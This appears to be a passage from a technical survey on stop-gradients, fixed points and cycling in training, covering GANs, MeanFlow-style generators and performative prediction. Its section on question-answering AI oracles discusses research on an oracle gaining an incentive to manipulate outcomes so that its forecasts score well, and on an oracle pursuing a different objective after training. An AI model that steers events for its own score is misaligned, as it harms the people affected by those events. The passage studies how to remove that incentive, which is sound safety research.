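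In a related result, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher showed that when training in two-player games is noisy, a broad group of algorithms can converge to attracting cycles that contain no fixed point. Results of this kind use games constructed for the purpose, so they rule out a universal guarantee but don't show how common such games are.

### Contrastive divergence

Contrastive divergence is an older training method with a hidden stop-gradient. It trains models that assign each configuration a probability proportional to the exponential of some score. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the average gradient of the score on real data minus its average on samples from the model. Drawing exact samples takes a lot of computation, so contrastive divergence starts from a real data point and takes only a few random steps towards the model's distribution. It treats the samples this produces as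 constants, although they depend on the model's parameters.

A model with two binary variables shows how this destroys the potential. Let u and v be 0 or 1, with probability proportional to exp(wuv + bu + cv). We keep w fixed and train b and c. Starting from a data pair, one round of sampling redraws u given v, and then redraws v given the new u. The updates are

b′ = (average u in the data) − (average redrawn u),

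c′ = (average v in the data) − (average redrawn v).

The redrawn u depends on b but not on c. The redrawn v depends on both, because its draw uses the new u. So b affects the update to c, but c doesn't affect the update to b, and the updates have no potential unless w = 0. For example, if w = 1, b = c = 0 and v is always 0 in the data, the derivative of c's update with respect to b is −0.058, while the derivative of b's update with respect to c is 0. With infinitely many rounds, both would be −0.053, because the samples would come from the model itself and training would follow the true gradient.

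This small example doesn't cycle. The update to b depends only on b, so b settles first and c settles after it, provided both values of each variable occur in the data or a little weight decay keeps the biases finite. In *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence*, Sutskever and Tieleman (2010) proved that the one-round update for restricted Boltzmann machines, a family of networks with binary units, is not the gradient of any function. They also made training cycle indefinitely, but they had to add a specially designed penalty, so their result gives little reason to expect cycles in ordinary use.

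### How often training cycles

Rotation is a practical problem mainly in GANs. Mescheder and colleagues say that GAN training often fails to converge. They also cite earlier measurements of a GAN trained on a ring of narrow clusters. Its Jacobian had eigenvalues close to the imaginary axis, which means that rotation was much stronger than attraction. Letcher and colleagues trained a GAN on 16 clusters of points in the plane. Ordinary simultaneous updates failed completely, while their adjusted updates converged quickly. On a 75-dimensional normal distribution, a GAN trained with ordinary updates learned the spread of the data along only one of its main directions, while one trained with the adjusted updates learned approximately all of them.

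Even GANs do not always cycle. When the real and generated data both spread smoothly over the whole space, unpenalized training converges locally under some further conditions. The cycling arises when the data lie on a set with fewer dimensions than the space, such as the single point in the two-parameter example. Mescheder and colleagues argue that natural images may also lie on such a set.

There seems to be no comparable evidence for self-supervised encoders. The experiments by Grill and colleagues, Chen and He, and Ponce and colleagues show useful encoders, collapse and slow deterioration, but no limit cycle. Ponce and colleagues' 10,000 small simulations all converged, and the two-weight network provably cannot cycle. However, a cycle in a large network could easily be invisible in the loss and accuracy curves. The loss is constant on both cycles at the start of this section, and accuracy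 might not change much if the cycle passes through similar encoders. The video encoder's loss rose and its steps didn't shrink. This would also happen on the way to a limit cycle, but noise and slow drift are simpler explanations.

Measuring the distance between parameters k steps apart can distinguish noise from drift, and it would also reveal a limit cycle. As k increases, the distance would rise and then fall almost to zero when k reaches the number of steps in one cycle.

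For losses of the form ½‖θ − sg(T(θ))‖², an oscillation around a fixed point can grow only if the target moves further than the parameters in some direction. The Jacobian of the update at the fixed point is the derivative of T minus the identity, so the point repels only if the derivative of T has an eigenvalue with real part above 1. In the limit-cycle example, the derivative's eigenvalues are 2 ± i. In the three-state ring, the discount keeps them all at size 0.9 or less, so oscillations die out.

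This condition assumes small steps, but a target network can make the steps large. Take T(θ) = Qθ, whose eigenvalues ±i have real part zero. If the target moves continuously with the parameters, θ spirals into the origin, with its distance shrinking at rate 1. If training instead runs each regression to its minimum before refreshing the target, each refresh turns θ by 90 degrees, and the parameters return to their starting point after four refreshes.

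## One-step image generators trained on their own derivatives

Some image generators turn random noise into a picture in a single step. During training, the target for each step contains the network's own current derivatives, so the target moves as the network learns. *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) introduced MeanFlow, a well-known method of this kind. MeanFlow is correct only with its stop-gradient, because without it the right generator is not a fixed point of training.

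### From many small steps to one jump

MeanFlow builds on flow matching. To make a training example, we draw some noise x₀, a real image x₁ and a time t between 0 and 1, and mix them:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁.

As t increases, the mixture moves along a straight line at the constant velocity ẋ = x₁ − x₀. Many lines pass through the same point x on their way to different images, and v(t, x) is the average of their velocities. A network can learn v by regression on ẋ. To generate an image, we start from fresh noise and move at velocity v until t = 1.

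The paths that follow v are usually curved, so a computer must take many small steps along them, each with its own evaluation of the network. A flow map replaces these steps. It is the function F(t, u, x) that gives the position at time u of the path that passes through x at time t, so F(0, 1, x₀) turns noise into an image at once. (In this section F is a flow map, not an update field.) The network learns the average velocity f, where

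F(t, u, x) = x + (u − t) f(t, u, x).

For example, if x is a single number and v(t, x) = x, the path that starts at 1 ends at e ≈ 2.718. One step at the starting velocity would end at 2, while one step at the average velocity, about 1.718, ends at e.

If we slide the starting point along a path, the end point stays the same. So F does not change when t increases and x moves at velocity v:

∂_t F + (∂_x F)v = 0.

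Here ∂_x F is the matrix of derivatives of the end point with respect to the starting point. In terms of f, the equation becomes

f = v + (u − t)(∂_t f + (∂_x f)v).

As *Preconditioned One-Step Generative Modeling for Bayesian Inverse Problems in Function Spaces* (2026) explains, training replaces the unknown v with the velocity ẋ of the sampled line. The MeanFlow loss is then

½E‖f − ẋ − (u − t) sg(∂_t f + (∂_x f)ẋ)‖²,

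with f and its derivatives evaluated at (t, u, x_t). (The original version runs time from image to noise, which only changes some signs.) The target is the sampled velocity plus a correction from the network's own derivatives. *MeanAudio* (2025), which uses the same method to generate sound, puts the stop-gradient around the whole target. The update is the same, because ẋ comes from the data and does not depend on the parameters. When u = t the correction vanishes and the loss is ordinary flow matching.

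### The stop-gradient regression theorem

Shen and colleagues prove a theorem that locates the fixed points of this loss and many others. Let x be the input, which for MeanFlow consists of two times and a position, and let y be a random label. The loss is

½E‖f(x) − sg(T[f, y](x))‖²,

where the target T is affine in y. This means that T[f, y] = P[f] + Q[f]y + Ry, where P and Q may depend on f and R does not. Then f is a fixed point exactly when

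f(x) = T[f, E[y|x]](x)

for every x that training covers. The random label drops out and only its average remains. The proof has three steps.

1. Change f to f + εh for some smooth function h, but leave the copy of f inside the stop-gradient alone. The loss changes at the rate E[(f(x) − T[f, y](x)) · h(x)].
2. Average over y at each x. Since T is affine in y, its average is T evaluated at the average label. The semi-gradient is therefore g(x) = f(x) − T[f, E[y|x]](x).
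3. If g is not zero at some x, choose h to be a small bump around x that points in the direction of g. The rate is then positive, so f is not a fixed point.

The second step would fail for a target such as y². If y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average of y² is 1 but the square of the average of y is 0.

The third step assumes the model can change its output near one input without changing it elsewhere. A real network has a limited number of parameters, so its updates can cancel out while g is still nonzero in many places. TD learning with linear estimates has the same limitation and can stop at values that do not satisfy the Bellman equation.

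For MeanFlow the average label is v, so f is a fixed point exactly when it satisfies the equation for the average velocity given above. Shen and colleagues show that the true flow map is the only smooth solution. For any smooth solution, F(t, u, x) stays constant along a true path as the starting time t increases to u. At t = u it equals the path's endpoint, because F(u, u, x) = x, so it equals that endpoint at every earlier t as well.

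The smoothness requirement rules out collapse. A generator that maps every starting point to the same image c also satisfies ∂_t F + (∂_x F)v = 0 for t < u, since both derivatives are zero. But its average velocity, (c − x)/(u − t), grows without limit as t approaches u.

### When the loss still identifies the fixed points

The nominal loss splits into two parts:

L[f] = ½E‖g(x)‖² + V[f], with V[f] = ½E‖(Q[f] + R)(y − E[y|x])‖².

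The first part is zero exactly at the fixed points. The second, V, measures how much of the label's randomness reaches the target. Shen and colleagues call a target's label noise additive if Q does not depend on f. V is then constant, so if any fixed points exist, they are exactly the functions with the lowest nominal loss.

MeanFlow does not satisfy this condition, because its target multiplies ẋ by the network's derivative ∂_x f. A later version, improved MeanFlow, satisfies it by replacing ẋ inside the stop-gradient with f(t, t, x), the network's estimate of v, so the randomness of the label no longer passes through the network.

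Additive noise does not guarantee that a fixed point attracts. The earlier limit-cycle loss trivially satisfies the corresponding condition because it has no random labels, but its only fixed point repels.

### Why the full gradient shrinks the outputs

For MeanFlow, Q[f] + R equals ∂_x F, so

V = ½E‖(∂_x F)(ẋ − v)‖².

A generator can lower V by making ∂_x F smaller, which brings the end points of different paths closer together. At the true flow map, the first part of the loss is at its minimum, but V can still decrease. Shen and colleagues calculate V's gradient there and prove that it is not zero for normally distributed data. Without the stop-gradient, training therefore moves away from the true flow map. The stop-gradient makes training treat ∂_x F inside the target as a constant, so V has no effect on the average update.

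Suppose the noise and the data are both standard normal numbers, and consider jumps from t = ½ to u = 1. The true flow map multiplies distances by √2, and ẋ has variance 2 around its average, so the correct generator's nominal loss on these jumps is ½ × 2 × 2 = 2. A generator that sends everything to one point has zero loss. Doing this for very short jumps would require enormous velocities, so training with the full gradient shrinks the outputs only partly.

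Goldstein and colleagues computed this compromise for data with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Their model had two parameters, the mean and standard deviation of its outputs, and could represent the true flow map exactly. With the stop-gradient, training leads to the correct values for both. Without it, training leads to the correct mean but a standard deviation of about 0.41. Using the full gradient causes the same kind of error in value learning.

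The fault lies in replacing v with ẋ, since the full gradient would lead to the true flow map if the loss contained v itself. Goldstein and colleagues' own method, SGFlow, keeps ẋ but subtracts an estimate of the extra variance. Its loss is

E‖∂_t F + (∂_x F)ẋ‖² − E‖(∂_x F)(ẋ − sg(f(t, t, x_t)))‖².

The second term uses f(t, t, x_t) as an estimate of v. This method provably has the same fixed points as gradient descent on the loss with the true v.

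SGFlow also depends on its stop-gradient. In training examples where u = t, ∂_x F is the identity matrix and ∂_t F is −f, so the two terms are equal and the nominal loss is zero, whatever velocity the network predicts. These examples still train f to match v through the first term, but only because the stop-gradient keeps the gradients of the two terms from cancelling.

### No potential for either method

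Shen and colleagues prove that MeanFlow's semi-gradient is not the gradient of any twice continuously differentiable function of f. They apply the symmetry test to small changes in f instead of directions in parameter space.

Start from f = 0. If f changes by h, the average target changes by (u − t)(∂_t h + (∂_x h)v). For h₁ = t² and h₂ = t, these changes are 2t(u − t) and u − t. A potential would require

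E[2t(u − t) · t] = E[t² · (u − t)],

but the left side is twice the right. If the pairs of times are uniform over t < u, the two sides are 0.067 and 0.033. The same two functions show that improved MeanFlow has no potential either.

Goldstein and colleagues prove that SGFlow's updates are not the gradient of any function, using the two-parameter loss used earlier to introduce the symmetry test, (θ₁d)² − (θ₁(d − sg(θ₂)))². This is SGFlow's loss for a single training example with one-dimensional data, where θ₁ is the value of ∂_x F, θ₂ is the network's velocity estimate f(t, t, x), d is the sampled velocity, and ∂_t F is zero.

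In that example θ₂ never changes, but the full method also trains on pairs with u = t. Such a pair adds 2(θ₂ − d) to the semi-gradient in θ₂. This term does not depend on θ₁, so the cross-derivatives still differ by the same amount and there is still no potential. Training does not cycle, however, because θ₂ now converges to d and θ₁ then shrinks to zero at rate 2d².

### Why idealized training converges

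For MeanFlow, Shen and colleagues found an exact formula for the whole course of training. Let τ be training time, and suppose that f changes at the rate −g at every input, as it could if the network had unlimited capacity. Then F changes at the rate

(u − t)(∂_t F + (∂_x F)v).

The expression in the second bracket is the rate at which F changes as its starting point slides along a true path. Training therefore gives each starting point the value that F previously had slightly further along the same path. If F₀ is the initial network's map and F* the true flow map, the result after training time τ is

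F_τ(t, u, x) = F₀(s, u, F*(t, s, x)), with s = u − e^(−τ)(u − t).

This map follows the true path up to the hand-off time s and then uses the initial network for the rest of the jump. As training continues, s approaches u, so the initial network's share of the jump shrinks to zero.

In the example with v(t, x) = x, suppose the initial network leaves every point where it is. The jump that starts at x = 1 and goes from time 0 to time 1 then ends at e^s. This is 1.88 after τ = 1 and 2.70 after τ = 5, close to the correct 2.718.

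The formula also shows that the largest mean squared error of f over all pairs of times (t, u) is a Lyapunov function, where the error for each pair is averaged over the positions x_t. Since true paths carry the distribution at time t to the distribution at time s, the error for (t, u) after training time τ is e^(−2τ) times the initial error for (s, u). If the largest error is finite at the start, it falls at least as fast as e^(−2τ), so idealized MeanFlow training cannot cycle, even though it has no potential.

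The proof for MeanFlow covers training from scratch. For improved MeanFlow, Shen and colleagues assume that earlier training has already made f(t, t, x) exactly equal to v. They show that any error in this velocity shrinks as e^(−τ), so the assumption may be removable, but their convergence proof requires it. They simulated the idealized equations on grids with one to five spatial dimensions, and the results matched the formula almost perfectly. These simulations check the algebra but don't test training with an actual network.

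The continuous-time assumption is stronger here than in value learning. Suppose the initial error in f is (u − t)ⁿ. In continuous time it shrinks at rate n + 1. A discrete step with learning rate η multiplies it by 1 − η(n + 1), so the error grows if n + 1 is greater than 2/η. At η = 0.1 this happens for every n from 20 upwards, and no fixed learning rate prevents it for all n. A real network may have difficulty producing such steep errors, but the theorem does not prove this.

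Holding the target fixed for longer makes this worse. If each regression finishes before the target is refreshed, each round multiplies an error of (u − t)ⁿ by −n, so even (u − t)² doubles in size. The discount prevents this growth in value estimates that have a separate parameter for each state.

The result can also fail when the network has limited capacity, as happened in the spiral example from value learning. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that finite networks and noisy training may behave differently from their idealized version.

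### Comparing placements on real images

Shen and colleagues also tested how the placement of the stop-gradient affects image quality. They used two losses that require the network's jumps to agree with its own velocity estimate. The Eulerian loss slides the starting point of a jump along a path, as MeanFlow does. The Lagrangian loss slides the end point, using the equation ∂_u F = v(u, F). In both, f(t, t, x) stands in for v, and a separate flow-matching term trains it. They compared three placements:

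- With no stop-gradient, training follows a true gradient, and the true flow map is the only minimum. The variance problem does not arise, because the sampled velocity ẋ appears only in the flow-matching term.
- The original placement, which Boffi and colleagues recommended, blocks the gradient through only part of the target. Nobody has worked out its fixed points.
- The "slim" placement blocks the gradient through everything except one occurrence of f. The regression theorem then applies, and the true flow map is the only fixed point of the combined loss.

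Shen and colleagues also prove that the slim placement converges under the same idealized conditions, again starting from an exact velocity. In the Lagrangian case the order is reversed, so the initial network makes the first part of each jump and the true flow map makes the rest. The updates from neither slim loss are the gradient of any function.

The slim placement also saves memory. The losses contain derivatives of the network with respect to its inputs, and the other two placements require differentiating some of these derivatives again with respect to the parameters.

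The table gives CIFAR-10 results after 200,000 training steps, averaged over three runs. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. A flow map can also generate an image in several shorter jumps, and the table includes results for 1, 10 and 100 jumps.

| Loss and placement | FID, 1 jump | FID, 10 jumps | FID, 100 jumps | Peak memory (GiB) |
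|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eulerian, none | 34.3 | 11.8 | 4.9 | 64.6 |
| Eulerian, original | 122.0 | 18.7 | 5.8 | 50.0 |
| Eulerian, slim | 25.4 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 31.2 |
| Lagrangian, none | 291.9 | 10.7 | 3.2 | 60.8 |
| Lagrangian, original | 25.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 41.0 |
| Lagrangian, slim | 47.6 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 26.9 |

For the Eulerian loss, the slim placement is better at every number of jumps and uses about half as much memory as training without a stop-gradient. For the Lagrangian loss, it saves a similar share of memory and nearly matches the original placement at 10 and 100 jumps. But with a single jump, the setting one-step generators are meant for, the slim placement is clearly worse despite its proven fixed point. Its FID is 47.6, compared with 25.3 for the original placement. The standard deviation between runs was 0.5 or less for both, so chance does not explain the gap.

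In shorter runs on ImageNet, the slim Lagrangian loss scored 159.5 with a single jump and the original scored 152.8, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. The slim Eulerian loss had the best single-jump score, at 128.7. All these scores are poor because the runs were too short to produce good images in one jump.

Following a true gradient did not ensure good results either. The Lagrangian loss without a stop-gradient has the right minimum, and its training updates follow its gradient, but it had by far the worst single-jump score on CIFAR-10.

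Goldstein and colleagues' comparison on the same images supports the same conclusion. MeanFlow had the better FID with one jump, at 8.67 to SGFlow's 37.29, but SGFlow did better with ten, at 4.00 to MeanFlow's 5.26. In theory, both methods have the true flow map as their only fixed point, so the differences must come from what the theorems leave out, such as how quickly a finite network learns long jumps and how noisy its updates are.

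## Forecasts that change what they forecast

In the methods so far, the target moves because the network computes it. A forecast can also move its own target through the people who act on it. If a newspaper reports that a bank run is likely, its readers may withdraw their money and cause one. If a bank rates a borrower as risky and charges more interest, the borrower becomes more likely to default. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative.

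Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p for some event, and the announcement changes the event's true probability to f(p). Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. With squared error, the expected loss is

L(p) = f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p².

This is the nominal loss, and it includes the forecast's effect on the event. A forecast is performatively optimal if it minimizes L. It is performatively stable if no other forecast would have a lower expected loss on the outcomes that this forecast produces. When the event's probability is held fixed, forecasting that probability minimizes expected squared error, so a forecast p is stable exactly when f(p) = p. A stable forecast is therefore accurate once people have reacted to it.

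### Accurate forecasts and low losses

If we hold the event's probability at q, the derivative of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² with respect to p is 2(p − q). Training with a stop-gradient on the outcome distribution therefore follows

p′ = 2(f(p) − p),

which is zero only at self-confirming forecasts. Near one of these, a small error grows at the rate 2(f′ − 1), where f′ is the slope of f. The forecast attracts if the slope is below 1 and repels if it is above 1.

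The full gradient has a second term:

−L′(p) = 2(f(p) − p) + (2p − 1)f′(p).

This term is the incentive to influence the event. It pushes the event's true probability down when p is below ½ and up when p is above ½, because nearly certain outcomes are easier to predict.

If f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p, the nominal loss is 0.1 + 0.4p − 0.2p², which rises from 0.1 at p = 0 to 0.3 at p = 1. The optimal forecast is therefore 0, although the event still happens 10% of the time. The stop-gradient update is 0.2 − 0.8p, which moves p to 0.25 from any starting point. The true probability there is also 0.25, but the loss is 0.1875, almost twice the minimum.

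The loss is the sum of the squared inaccuracy of the forecast, (p − f(p))², and the variance of the outcome, f(p)(1 − f(p)). At p = 0 these are 0.01 and 0.09, and at p = 0.25 they are 0 and 0.1875. The optimal forecast is p = 0, where the outcome is more predictable, which more than offsets the small inaccuracy. If stop-gradient training starts there, the nominal loss rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.1875 while the inaccuracy falls to zero.

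*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this conflict is the normal case. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, when the forecast doesn't influence the outcome, only reporting the true probability gives the highest expected score. Two examples are negative squared error and the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. For every such rule and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, the paper constructs an f whose only self-confirming forecast is that probability, but for which another forecast scores better. It also proves that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never accurate. This is because the first term in the formula above is zero at an accurate forecast, so the forecast can be optimal only if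 the second term is also zero. For squared error, that requires p = ½ or f′ = 0.

For two outcomes and squared error, an optimal forecast's error is at most the largest slope of f times the forecast's distance from ½, according to the same paper. In the example, this bound is 0.3 and the actual error is 0.1. In simulations with five outcomes and random linear influence, the average distance between the optimal forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

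For events with two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. One such rule gives the score e^(Kp)(1/K + y − p), where K is a large number. With the same f, the optimal forecast is 0.25 + 1.5/K, so at K = 60 the forecaster reports 0.275 and the true probability is 0.265. But at that K, the same small misreport lowers the expected score about 22,000 times as much when the true probability is ⅔ as when it is ½. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of accuracy has similarly uneven penalties, and that no rule achieves it for three or more outcomes. A stop-gradient avoids both problems because it removes the second term under any scoring rule.

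### Full retraining and small steps

Organizations often respond to changing data by retraining from scratch. Here, that means announcing a forecast p, measuring the event's resulting frequency f(p), and announcing that frequency as the next forecast. Small gradient steps move p only a fraction α of the way to f(p). Both methods have the same fixed points, but a fixed point can attract under one method and not the other.

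Retraining multiplies a small error by f′ in each round, so it converges only if f′ is between −1 and 1. Gradient steps, if small enough, converge whenever f′ is below 1, as Treutlein and Hudson prove in a forum post that preceded the 2023 paper. The difference matters when people react against a forecast. Suppose drivers avoid a road when they hear that a traffic jam is likely, and f(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p, cut off at 0 and 1. The forecast ½ is self-confirming. Retraining from 0.6 gives 0.35, 0.725, 0.1625 and 1, and then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Moving only a tenth of the way from p to f(p) shrinks the error by a quarter per step.

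Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and the data respond weakly enough to the model. They combine these conditions into a number that must be below 1, which later papers call ρ. For squared-error forecasts of a single event, ρ is the largest size of the slope of f. If any of the conditions fails, retraining can fail to converge. For these forecasts, their result for gradient steps requires a slope below ½. This is stricter than necessary, since gradient steps converge in the first example with a slope of 0.6.

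They also simulated a bank that uses a real credit data set to predict defaults, while applicants adjust details such as their number of credit lines to look safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants changed their details slightly and diverged when they changed them a lot. The applicants' reactions came from a formula, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but doesn't measure how real applicants behave.

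With three outcomes, retraining can produce a longer cycle. Suppose each outcome's announced probability becomes the true probability of the next outcome, with outcome 1 following outcome 3. Retraining from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), then (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), and then the starting forecast again. The only self-confirming forecast gives each outcome a probability of ⅓, and retraining never gets closer to it.

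A step of size α multiplies the distance to the uniform forecast by √(1 − 3α + 3α²), which is 1 for full retraining (α = 1) and less than 1 for any smaller step. At α = 0.1 it is 0.854, so the forecasts spiral inwards and get very close to the uniform forecast long before they complete a turn. The update field has no potential, because the forecast for outcome 1 affects the update for outcome 2 but not the reverse, but the squared distance to the uniform forecast is a strict Lyapunov function.

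The nominal loss, summed over the three outcomes, is twice the sum of the squared probabilities. Retraining keeps it at 0.76, while small steps lower it to its minimum of 0.667. The uniform forecast is both stable and optimal here because the influence term for squared error is zero at that forecast. This is one of the rare exceptions to the conflict between stability and optimality.

With two outcomes, other scoring rules multiply f(p) − p by a positive factor, which changes only the speed of training. With three or more, they multiply it by a positive definite matrix, which can turn an attracting forecast into a repelling one, as unequal learning rates did in an earlier two-parameter example. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore prove convergence only if the forecast's influence on the outcome is weak enough, and it must be weaker the more unevenly the matrix stretches different directions.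 For squared error, their condition requires f to shrink all small differences between forecasts. In the three-outcome example, f preserves the size of these differences, so the example just misses the condition, although training still converges with small steps.

### Several self-confirming forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose forecast p of a bank run changes the true probability to

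f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

There are three self-confirming forecasts. The table gives the slope and the nominal loss at each.

| Forecast | Slope of f | Nominal loss | Attracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.09 | yes |
| 0.6 | 1.225 | 0.24 | no |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.09 | yes |

Training that starts below 0.6 ends at 0.1, and training that starts above 0.6 ends at 0.9. So if the first forecast is 0.59, the bank will probably be safe, and if it is 0.61, the bank will probably fail. Both outcomes have the same loss, so we cannot tell from the loss which one to expect.

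The performatively optimal forecast is worse than either for the bank's customers. The nominal loss is lowest at p = 1, where it is 0.054. A forecaster who minimizes it would announce that a bank run is certain, and the true probability of a run would become 94.6%.

If the forecaster learns from individual outcomes, chance also affects where the forecasts end up. Suppose the forecast starts at ½ and then equals the share of past periods with a run. The probability of a run in the first period is 47.6%. If there is one, the next forecast is 1 and the probability rises to 94.6%; otherwise the next forecast is 0 and the probability falls to 8.1%. The first outcome therefore usually determines whether the forecasts end near 0.9 or near 0.1.

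The size of the steps can also matter. If f has a slope below −1 at a self-confirming forecast, small steps can settle there, while retraining overshoots and may end somewhere else. So predicting the result requires knowing the starting forecast and the training procedure as well as f.

### AI systems that only answer questions

Some researchers have proposed building oracles, AI systems that make predictions but don't pursue goals of their own. But as the bank-run example shows, if training rewards an oracle for its score and takes into account how its predictions affect the outcome, it creates an incentive to make the world more predictable, whether or not that is good for anyone. Treutlein and Hudson study stop-gradients as a way to remove this incentive.

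The simplest training scheme needs no special code. The oracle announces p, the trainers wait for the outcome y, and they take a gradient step on the score of p given y. By then y is a recorded number, so the gradient ignores the oracle's influence on it. For squared error, the average step is proportional to f(p) − p, as with an explicit stop-gradient. The trainers can also collect a batch of outcomes for each forecast, or train on the average score over all past outcomes. For training on all past outcomes, Treutlein and Hudson prove that if the forecasts converge to a probability strictly between 0 and 1, that probability is self-confirming.

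Other common training methods bring the incentive back. Trainers could have the oracle try random forecasts, then reinforce those that score well, as in policy-gradient training. In the example with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p, forecasts near 0 score best on average, so the oracle would learn to announce 0. Learning the average score for each forecast and picking the best one has the same effect. A search over training settings also has this effect if it keeps the version of the oracle with the highest total score, even if each version trains with a stop-gradient. The stop-gradient therefore has to apply to the whole selection process, including the choices engineers make between runs.

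Dividing the influence among many forecasters has nearly the same effect as a stop-gradient. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a prediction market in which the public forecast is a weighted average of the traders' forecasts, and each trader maximizes their own score. A trader with little weight can barely affect the event, so they can improve their score almost only by being accurate. With f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p and squared error, we can solve for the equilibrium among equally weighted traders. Three traders all announce 0, as a single forecaster would. Ten announce 0.206 when the true probability is 0.224, and a hundred announce 0.246 when it is 0.248.

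A stop-gradient could also arise without anyone designing it. An oracle trained only on historical data cannot change that data, so it gains nothing by learning to influence outcomes. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that such an oracle might later adjust its forecasts to match its beliefs about the world, while updating those beliefs to account for its forecasts. If this process settles, the result is a self-confirming forecast. They do not test this hypothesis on a trained model. They also caution that, on new questions, a trained model may pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on.

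Even a working stop-gradient doesn't make an oracle harmless. Treutlein and Hudson warn that the oracle may still steer events towards a self-confirming forecast to be accurate. Suppose that announcing a probability p for some disaster makes its actual probability f(p) = 0.3 + 0.65p. The only self-confirming forecast is then about 0.857, and training leads there from any starting forecast, although announcing 0 would have kept the risk at 30%. Treutlein and Hudson therefore consider it safest to ask only about things the oracle cannot influence. Otherwise, they prefer oracles with a stop-gradient, since these report what they believe and don't choose among self-confirming forecasts to serve a goal. Users could then try to ask only questions whose only self-confirming answer is safe.

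### When no single forecast is stable

If f is continuous, at least one self-confirming forecast exists, but finding one can be very hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which computer scientists do not expect any efficient algorithm. The proof encodes arbitrary fixed-point problems as performative stability problems, much as a squared distance with a stop-gradient can represent any update field. The difficulty arises in models with many parameters. With a single probability p and a continuous f, we can find a self-confirming forecast by repeatedly halving an interval in which f(p) − p changes sign.

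If f jumps, there may be no stable forecast. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the event is certain if p is below ½ and impossible otherwise, so every forecast is wrong and retraining alternates between 0 and 1. Such jumps occur when people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where students receive extra help if their predicted probability of graduating is below a cutoff, and the graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

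Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the outcomes that the mixture produces. They prove that no-regret algorithms, a large family that includes gradient descent on convex losses, find stable mixtures however people respond. The average loss of a no-regret algorithm approaches that of the best single model in hindsight for any sequence of outcomes. This holds even if each outcome depends on the model in use at the time, so a random choice among all the models used so far is approximately stable. An earlier result by Perdomo (2025) covered only squared error and predictions that influence a yes-or-no outcome.

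For squared-error forecasts of a single event, one version of their gradient descent forecasts the average of all past outcomes. After T rounds, the expected loss of the mixture is within (1 + ln T)/T of the loss of the best single forecast on the same outcomes, or about 0.008 after 1,000 rounds. In the example with the jump, the forecasts approach ½ and the event happens about half the time, so the average loss is about ¼. No constant forecast would do better on those outcomes. A mixture of the forecasts 0 and 1 isn't stable, because each has a loss of 1 and a constant forecast of ½ would have a loss of ¼.

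This approach requires announcing a new model in every round, which may be expensive or disruptive. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) derives the existence of stable mixtures directly from the minimax theorem of game theory. According to Farina and Perdomo, algorithms for minimax problems can then find such a mixture with few deployments.

Farina and Perdomo read their theorem as explaining why gradient descent prevents runaway feedback loops. But forecasts can keep moving even when their mixture is stable. With three outcomes, f(p) can equal p plus a small multiple of the earlier limit-cycle field, shrunk to fit within the set of possible forecasts. Forecasts updated by small gradient steps then circle indefinitely. Over a full cycle, their average loss is lower than that of any constant forecast, and the difference equals their average squared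 distance from that constant forecast. The mixture of forecasts on the cycle is therefore stable, although none of them is accurate.

Treutlein and Hudson use a stricter standard that rules this out. They compare the forecaster with an expert who knows the true probability f(p) in each round and can change forecasts to match. Under mild conditions, the average gap between their scores goes to zero only if the forecaster's average inaccuracy does too. Forecasts on the cycle fail this test. So do those in the example with the jump, where the expert would be right every time and the forecaster's error stays near ½.
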